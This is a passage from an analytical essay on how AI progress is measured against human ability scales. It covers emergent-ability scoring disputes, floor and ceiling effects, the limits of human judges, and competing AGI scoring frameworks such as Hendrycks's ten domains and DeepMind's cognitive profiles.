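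Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the main measures show no such slowdown. He said time horizons had kept growing steadily, and somewhat faster in the period when developers relied less on scaling up imitation. Imitating humans also doesn't necessarily limit a model to human performance, as Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. One simple way a model can do better is by averaging out individual errors. If eleven doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. A model that learned to give the most common answer would therefore be right more often than any of the doctors it imitated.

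The strongest evidence against a ceiling is a recent result in mathematics. In 2026, the economist Noah Smith reported on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had struggled with for 87 years. Smith wrote that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. The result also counts against the view in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that models recombine known pieces in predictable ways and had produced no equivalent of "move 37", AlphaGo's famously unexpected move. But a weaker form of the imitation argument survives. Reinforcement learning in mathematics can reward correct answers that no human wrote. In fields where nobody can easily check answers, developers depend more on human examples, and progress may well slow near the level of the people who wrote them.

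Another participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge. In this view, performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, so models cross the human range slowly even if a tiny change to a brain could turn an idiot into a genius. The participant's evidence was that models need far more examples than people do to learn something. Someone who replied questioned whether general intelligence exists apart from knowing how to solve particular kinds of problem, and noted that developers of game-playing programs had hardly tried to make them learn from fewer games, because extra games cost almost nothing. The knowledge explanation seems plausible to me as a partial account of early chatbots, but it is less able to explain a disproof that specialists with the same literature had failed to find.

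The most radical defence is that current models don't belong on the chart at all. Ruthenis argued that if their underlying algorithms differ in kind from those of the human brain, their progress is little evidence of how fast a brain-like AI would go from "dumb human" to "smart human". Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and doom 1*, expects a future kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation. He guesses that getting from the point where such AI is relevant at all to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions estimated in the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. A critic replied that modern language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop.

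Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also keep language models off the chart, but they think the chart itself is flawed, because a single line can't rank minds with such different strengths. That seems the better reason. If a system can settle a famous conjecture and still not belong anywhere between the village idiot and Einstein, the chart no longer ranks minds by what they can do. It might still be right about some future AI, but nothing that has happened so far could count as evidence for or against it.

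### The record to late 2026

AI crossed the human range quickly in mathematics. In 2020, GPT-3 could do only very basic arithmetic, and six years later AI was answering questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer. Grace wrote in 2015 that it wasn't clear why a general method should progress faster than narrow programs, and that general AI would probably take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. Six years is consistent with "some time", but it is far less than the four decades people might have expected from chess. The period would be longer if we counted from the first program of any kind, as the chess history does, because computers were already proving simple theorems in the 1950s.

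Vision looks different because there is no single date on which AI entered or left the human range, and so no single crossing time. AI matched a trained person on ImageNet in 2015, but ImageNet tested only the labelling of pictures. AI crossed the human range on that task long before it could see reliably in general, and the best models in late 2026 still miss some questions about pictures that most people find easy.

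Years are also a poor measure of width, because the resources behind AI have grown so fast. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. The best person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so reaching that level from the median would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase. That makes the human range very wide when measured in compute, but AI would cross it in a little over three years if effective compute grew as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, by 100,000 times in four years. This may be why both sides think the evidence supports them.

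The explanations make different predictions. If imitation is what slows AI down, models should pass the best people quickly in mathematics and programming but stay longer near the level of good human work in fiction or legal argument. A model that overtook the best novelists as fast as it overtook average ones would be strong evidence against this explanation. If models are using knowledge in place of intelligence, they should do much worse on problems that reading doesn't help with. If the human range is wide, progress per tenfold increase in compute should be about the same in all these areas, including any where AI is still below the weakest people. Byrnes's view will remain untested until somebody builds the kind of AI he has in mind. It would help if he and others who share his view said beforehand how they would recognise that kind of AI.

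## Why gains can fail to show on a human scale

Whether the human range is wide or narrow, AI can improve a great deal without its place on a human scale changing. The system may still be below the lowest human level, or the test may give no credit for partial success. Judges may be unable to see the improvement, or they may have changed the standard.

### Below the lowest human mark

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that systems of different ability all get the lowest score. Human scales have a high floor because even a small child can do many things.

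A commenter on an online forum illustrated the problem with invented numbers. On this scale, a dog is at 19, a human at 20 and an unmistakably superhuman intelligence at 21. AI was at 2 or 3 in the 1980s and rose to between 10 and 15 over the next forty years. Most people saw little progress because the best systems were less intelligent than even the dumbest dog that whole time.

On the most generous reading, AI went from 3 to 15 in forty years. At that pace, it would take another 13 years to reach the dog's level, but then less than seven to pass the human level and become clearly superhuman. If people waited for dog-level AI before taking the subject seriously, most of the time before superhuman AI would already have passed.

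The commenter didn't explain how anyone could check that AI was at 15 and not still at 3. What we see of dogs and clumsy machines would fit either score. To tell them apart, we need a measure that still shows progress below the lowest human score. The commenter suggested that ordinary tests don't do this because many tasks we care about require several abilities at once, and a serious weakness in any one of them brings the score close to zero.

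### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it finishes the job with probability p¹⁰. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this reasoning round to find H, the number of steps a system can complete with probability s:

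H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column below takes s as 50%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Steps finished half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and people are 99% reliable at each step. A system that improves from 50% to 80% reliability per step closes 61% of the gap with people on single steps, but only 12% of the gap in finished jobs. Testers could easily miss the early part of that improvement. At 50%, the system finishes about one job in a thousand, so it will probably finish none in a test of 100 jobs. At 60%, it still has a better than even chance of finishing none, in which case the testers would report no progress.

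A test that is too easy also hides gains, which is called a ceiling effect. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% on single questions adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but the same improvement in accuracy per step raises the length of job that the system can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Real systems don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Among the models that answered without reasoning first, the best got almost every first step right, but its chance of still having the correct total fell below half within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned first didn't, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. Systems can also notice and correct their errors, which the formula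 rules out. The table therefore shows the shape of the curve better than it predicts any particular system's success rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 this became an argument about whether AI progress is predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Its charts showed performance staying flat as models grew, then suddenly rising. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable values), then did much better. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did clearly better.

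Flat scores can also lead people to the wrong explanation. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded without such a redesign, using about eight times as much computation.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created the jumps. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the option the model rates most probable is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums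 by roughly how many digits were wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. Adding more test questions also showed that even the smallest models got whole sums right more often than chance.

Wei and colleagues had already written that scoring by exact match might hide gradual gains. They found that on six tests the models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, partly because scores also jumped on tests where the answer is a single choice and can't be partly right.

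### Which jumps remain

Later work partly supports each side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 tests with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight tests, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, this threshold remained under a smoother measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Scores rose gradually past the threshold, but the rise was as hard to predict from the flat scores before it as a sudden jump would have been.

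Some of the abruptness comes from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. At some sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't. The groups remained distinct even under smooth scoring, but the share of successful copies rose gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they could see a sudden jump when the odds of success had been improving gradually. In an experiment with MMLU questions, the failing copies of one small model scored close to zero, well below what guessing would achieve, because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form. An apparent jump in knowledge may therefore come partly from learning the answer format.

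Even within a single training run, an ability can arrive abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models acquired skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, at random points in training. A skill appeared when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. Copying this attention pattern into a slightly earlier version of the model gave it most of the skill. Larger models learned sooner and more reliably.

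Averages can hide gains. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) both found that a smooth overall loss curve is the sum of many separate, sudden improvements at different times. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests on which opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both were improving, then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that scores also depend on how much probability a model gives to wrong options. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 40% but gives 45% to a wrong one, it still scores nothing.

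*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Smoother scoring is worth using because it often reveals progress when the original score is flat, but a jump can still follow when the smoother score is flat too.

### Judges who can't see the difference

People who use AI every day might seem well placed to say whether it is improving. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, argued that they often aren't. In late 2024, headlines in several major newspapers suggested that AI progress was slowing, and many people felt that chatbots had hardly changed since GPT-4. Lovely replied that the gains had moved to places where most people never look:

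- On the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, the best model barely beat chance in June 2023. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts, and o3 raised the score again in December.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which has AI agents fix real faults in software, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.
- METR set AI agents and human experts the same machine learning research tasks. The agents won when both had two hours. The median expert won with more time, but at eight hours the best agents still beat over a third of the experts.

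Lovely had made the same mistake. In June 2024 he wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, but in a companion post, Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he said he now thought he was wrong. TIME later removed one piece of evidence from his essay, a paper on AI in materials science that MIT had retracted. That weakens the claim that AI was already speeding up science in early 2025, but the test results don't depend on that paper.

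Experiments on whether people can recognise a stronger model mostly support Lovely. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, had 490 people compare it with the older GPT-4o in 850 conversations. The participants, who didn't know which model was which, preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, and rated them equal 9% of the time. The conversations covered topics such as life advice and venting but left out science and difficult reasoning, so they tested little of what OpenAI said it had improved.

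Surge AI had too few votes to support its claim of a clear preference for the older model, GPT-4o. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a reliable comparison needs about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is how far the winner's share is from one half. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 52.7% of the votes. Confirming a lead that small would take roughly 3,500 votes, and Surge AI had fewer than 800. The study does nearly rule out a strong preference for GPT-5.

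Harder questions can reveal differences between models that ordinary questions hide. LMArena runs a site where visitors enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, using data from December 2025, found Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 almost tied on general prompts, with ratings of 1460 and 1465. On the hardest prompts from expert users, Claude was rated 1545 and Grok 1440. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Claude's answer would beat Grok's about 65% of the time on the expert prompts and about half the time on the general ones. We can't tell from this whether the experts were better judges or just asked harder questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users asking typical questions, not how well a model does sustained work.

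What people have heard about a model may affect their judgement more than what it does. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people read a description of a model's abilities, then worked on three tasks with a model that was often not the one described. Their opinions matched the description more closely than the model's performance.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbots' advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Lay readers did not clearly find the answers that experts had judged perfect any easier to act on, though there were only 22 such answers, too few to rule out a modest effect. Correct advice still matters when readers can't recognise it, because a wrong answer could leave a stalker with access to someone's phone.

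### Redrawing the standard

People can also see a gain and then decide that it doesn't count. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes to Douglas Hofstadter the view that whenever a machine does something that had seemed uniquely human, we call the task mechanical and redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it. People treated chess as a symbol of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

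If AI rises from 40 to 60 on some scale while the standard for human level rises from 80 to 100, the gap stays at 40 points. Anyone who looks only at the gap will conclude that AI has not improved.

Some redrawing is justified, though, because the test was a poor proxy for the ability it was meant to indicate. Chess seemed a good test of thinking because people need to reason to play it well, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and couldn't do anything else. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but nobody could rely on it to keep track of a case for months or avoid inventing precedents, as a practising lawyer must. People who pointed this out were not moving the goalposts, because the exam was supposed to indicate those abilities.

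It is unfair to redraw the standard for human-level intelligence without naming something the system fails to do. If a future model handled whole cases as reliably as a good lawyer, and critics replied that it was only predicting text, no result could satisfy them. Writing the standard down beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks, helps guard against this.

The Scientific American article mentions a friend of its author who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. That is probably true, but they would also have assumed that anything able to talk so well could do the other things that good talkers can do. Their verdict would have been partly a mistake about what conversation shows, as we have since learned. We should stop treating conversation as evidence of those other abilities, while still acknowledging that machines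 could not always hold one.

### Does a gain matter if nobody can see or use it?

One objection is that a gain nobody can see or use may not be progress on anything that matters. The strength of this objection depends on why the gain is hidden.

For systems below the lowest human mark, a human scale reflects present usefulness but is misleading for forecasting. A robot that has gone from 3 to 15 on the commenter's scale still can't do a dog's job, but 15 is much closer to 19 than 3 is. A failing project would also claim "invisible progress", so anyone who claims it should have a measure that improved before earlier gains became visible. Training loss meets that standard for the models Du and colleagues studied, but the commenter's scale doesn't because nobody can measure where a system falls on it.

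An all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of how useful a system is today. A payroll department can't use a salary with four of its five digits correct. A smoother score, which gives partial credit, helps the department judge whether to expect a usable system next year or in ten years. If it ignores that score, it could be badly unprepared.

The objection is weakest where the judges can't see the difference, because other people may be able to use the gain. Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* argued in 2025 that AI already answers many easy questions almost perfectly, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", so those answers can't visibly improve. Progress on hard problems, such as those in the biosciences, continues but takes years to reach ordinary people, partly because clinical trials and drug approval are slow. Lovely was most concerned about AI that automates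 AI research, which the public would hardly notice until its effects were large. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress suggests he was right to focus on this. Some invisible gains are worthless, though. If a benchmark score rises but neither users nor specialists can find the improvement anywhere else, the developer may have just trained the model for the test.

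When people respond to a gain by changing the standard for human-level intelligence, they have seen the gain but dispute its importance. Sometimes they are right. Deep Blue's victory was a real advance in chess, but people could infer very little from it about when machines would be able to write, drive or do research.

### When a steady trend looks like a leap

Human reference points can also make progress look more sudden than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. A pass mark turns an underlying score Z into the probability A of exceeding some threshold τ:

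A = P(Z > τ)

Z can rise smoothly while A stays near zero, shoots up and then levels off. Ranking a system among people does much the same thing. Suppose adults average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 1, and a model gains exactly two points every year:

| Year | Model's score | Share of adults it beats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 48 | 2% |
| 3 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 52 | 98% |
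| 5 | 54 | 99.997% |

Newspapers that reported only the model's rank would describe a hopeless system, then an astonishing breakthrough, then a plateau. This illusion is stronger when human ability spans a narrower range. Deep Blue's win felt like a breakthrough too, although chess programs improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the best humans.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a claimed leap by replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where possible, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that came before the visible leap. A leap that passes these checks is more likely to be real, as some in the emergent-abilities dispute were.

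Famous open problems in mathematics are an extreme case, because the threshold for success is above anything a human has done. AI had settled none of the most famous ones before 2026, but that year it disproved the Jacobian conjecture and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either a steady rise in ability past the level of the best mathematicians or a real acceleration could produce this pattern. Easier tests show that the ability had been building for years. The best scores on MATH had passed 90% by 2024, and Obsolete reported that models went from 2% to 25% within months on a much harder benchmark. METR's estimate is separate evidence that progress has also sped up. A list of solved problems could not have shown that by itself, because it would have been empty in 2024 whether AI was one year or fifty years from solving them.

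## Uneven abilities and single scores

Many writers call an AI system's abilities "jagged" when it is far better than most people at some things and far worse at others. No single level describes such a system well, and neither does an average. If a model beats 99% of adults at mathematics and 11% at counting things in pictures, its average percentile is 55. That would place it slightly above the average adult, which is wrong for both tasks.

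### When one skill stops predicting another

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, because the small kiwis count too. Several models did much worse on problems like this than on the same problems without the extra detail.

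Mitchell also argues that tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorized thousands of books and a large part of the internet. A high score may therefore predict success for a person but not for a language model. Systems can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. A 2018 paper described a network that was very accurate at identifying malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

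These examples are old by the standards of AI, and newer models may well count the kiwis correctly. Mitchell's general claim is also too strong if we compare models with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found many abilities rising together as developers use more computing power for training. A model that is better than its predecessor at mathematics is therefore usually better at reading too. But we can't infer from this how either ability compares with a person's.

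### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the whole profile and then summarize it in one number. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on over a century of research with human test-takers, to decide which abilities a system needs to match a well-educated adult. In this research, psychologists give many people many different tests and use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of scores that rise and fall together. If people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, for example, one broader ability may explain both.

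The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based ten domains on the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, which they divided among narrower abilities. They then adapted human tests for each ability and judged how well two OpenAI models did.

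| Domain | Examples of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality; describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions; work out an unstated sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
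| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture; rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
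| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. They knew a great deal from their training but retained nothing from one session to the next. Developers partly compensate for this by giving the model more text to read, such as a whole collection of program files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

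A third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Pictures and sound also account for much of what GPT-5 still lacked. It missed six points in visual processing, four in auditory processing and six in the parts of working memory that involve more than text. Weak vision probably also explains some of the points it lost in reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text. A single weakness in vision can therefore lower a model's scores in several domains.

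Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, rather than anyone with a college degree. GPT-5's total of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical graduate's ability. Many graduates would presumably score below 100%, but the paper gives no scores for a sample of people, so we don't know how far below. Different graders could also reach different totals, because the framework specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions.

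The scale also has a ceiling in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't score any higher. The ceiling is reasonable if we only want to know whether AI has matched a well-educated adult, but it makes the total a poor measure of AI progress.

The 57% score is also out of date as of December 2026, because the leading models have improved a lot since GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used their published figures.

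Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary research and engineering would close most of the gaps, but that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. His threshold is sensible because a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, but one that scores above 95% must earn more than half the marks in every domain.

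### How to combine the domains

Adding or averaging the ten scores assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Other rules for combining the scores rely less on this assumption. The table compares a system that scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth with one that scores 60% in all ten.

| Rule | Nine domains at 90%, one at 10% | All ten at 60% | What the rule assumes |
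| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 82% | 60% | A gain of ten points in any domain makes up for a loss of ten in another |
| Geometric mean | 72% | 60% | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | 60% | Low scores count much more heavily than high ones |
| Minimum | 10% | 60% | Nothing makes up for the weakest domain |

The uneven system ranks ahead under the first two rules and behind under the last two. Raising its score in the weak domain from 10% to 20% would add one point to its arithmetic mean but double its minimum.

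These rules are closely related. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that includes all four. If sᵢ is the score in domain i and n is the number of domains, the generalized mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati didn't want to choose one value, so he averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The second figure is a point above the total in the table.)

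Fourati's general argument is good, but the figure of 24% looks more precise than it is. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 0.1% would give about 31%, and a floor of 1% about 39%. Nobody can test memory finely enough to say which floor is right, and the 24% depends on that choice too. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because scores on an easier test would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

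The stricter rules also have a serious floor effect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by the minimum, so it shows no progress over the two years between them. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be just three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Someone who followed only the geometric mean would see almost no change for years, then a large jump when one domain improved.

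Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, keeps the average but objects to equal weights. He argues that a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, whereas a slow one can still learn and reason. He proposes weighting each domain by how central it is to intelligence, based partly on how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people. His argument seems to call for giving memory more weight, but his illustrative weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7% and give more to mathematics, reading and knowledge. Applied to the published scores, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%. He presents them as a starting point and recommends reporting the results under several weightings.

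Dividing the domains differently can change the total, even if they are all weighted equally. Reynolds notes that long-term storage and retrieval are one broad ability in the theory of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If we merged them and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow. Its training hasn't changed overnight, so the first score must have depended on something missing from the second test, such as notes from earlier in the conversation. He proposes measuring whether the system's relative strengths and weaknesses stay the same under changed conditions, whether it retains what testers teach it, and whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts.

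Other proposals differ even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total weight to the average of several cognitive domains and half to sensing and movement. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would get 50%, but lacking a body would not lower its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) replaces the average with a series of levels. To reach a level, a system has to pass a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family.

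All the means give 100% to a system with full marks in every domain. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition of AGI, only how close it seems beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the tested systems clearly failed because their profiles were so uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly when they compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Yet they measure the distance to AGI with an arithmetic mean, in which strong domains make up for weak ones. They acknowledge that this could mislead and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

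The right rule for combining scores depends on what someone wants the system to do. A person who needs a contract translated doesn't care whether the translator can hear music, so a zero for rhythm shouldn't matter. An assistant who works on a legal case for a year has to remember it, and excellent algebra won't help with that, though a good filing system might. Whether one ability can stand in for another depends on the job, so no formula for averaging domain scores can capture it.

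### DeepMind's profile without a total

Google DeepMind's approach gives no total score, so it avoids the problem of combining domains. It grew out of the company's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, which combined percentile levels with a measure of generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation. The levels above "Competent" and "Expert" are "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman", better than everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a system can have a high level in a narrow field. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

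The general levels require a given percentile on most tasks, so a system could fail completely at some tasks and still qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This is an improvement, but two systems with the same degree of generality could still fail at quite different tasks.

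In March 2026 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a more detailed method. Their list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system goes through three stages:

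1. Testers give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and vary in format and in difficulty for people. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The ten percentages, with their uncertainties, make up its cognitive profile.

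A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. The profile shows which faculty is weak, while an average could hide the weakness. But testers still have to combine the scores from many different memory tasks into one memory score, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how they should do it.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. Very few people are above the median on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven would be. Requiring a system to be above the median on every faculty therefore sets a much higher standard than "as good as the median adult" suggests. A system could fall short of it and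 still have a better profile than most people.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this complicates some tests. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the search tool as a workaround that hides a weak memory. Someone who only wants a correct date may not care, but the difference matters if the system has to work with information that isn't on the internet.

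DeepMind illustrated the profiles with three hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests didn't exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that the results came out on June 1, 2026, and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering two tests with a partner and winning a prize for the one on executive functions.

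The nocode.tech article is mainly about complaints on an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. It is an opinion piece that also recommends particular software products, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the entries. An AI-written test could still be good. Researchers would have to check whether it measures the intended faculty in both people and models. The contest rewarded people for designing tests, and even a prize-winning test provides much less than a full profile of a real system.

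### Do human abilities fit machines?

Both frameworks divide intelligence into abilities that psychologists found by studying people. One objection is that these abilities may not be the right ones for machines. Factor analysis depends on differences between people, so an ability that every adult has equally won't appear as a factor. For example, nearly every adult understands that a ball still exists when it is under a cup, but some AI models have had trouble with this. A list based on human differences could therefore leave out abilities that all people have but machines lack.

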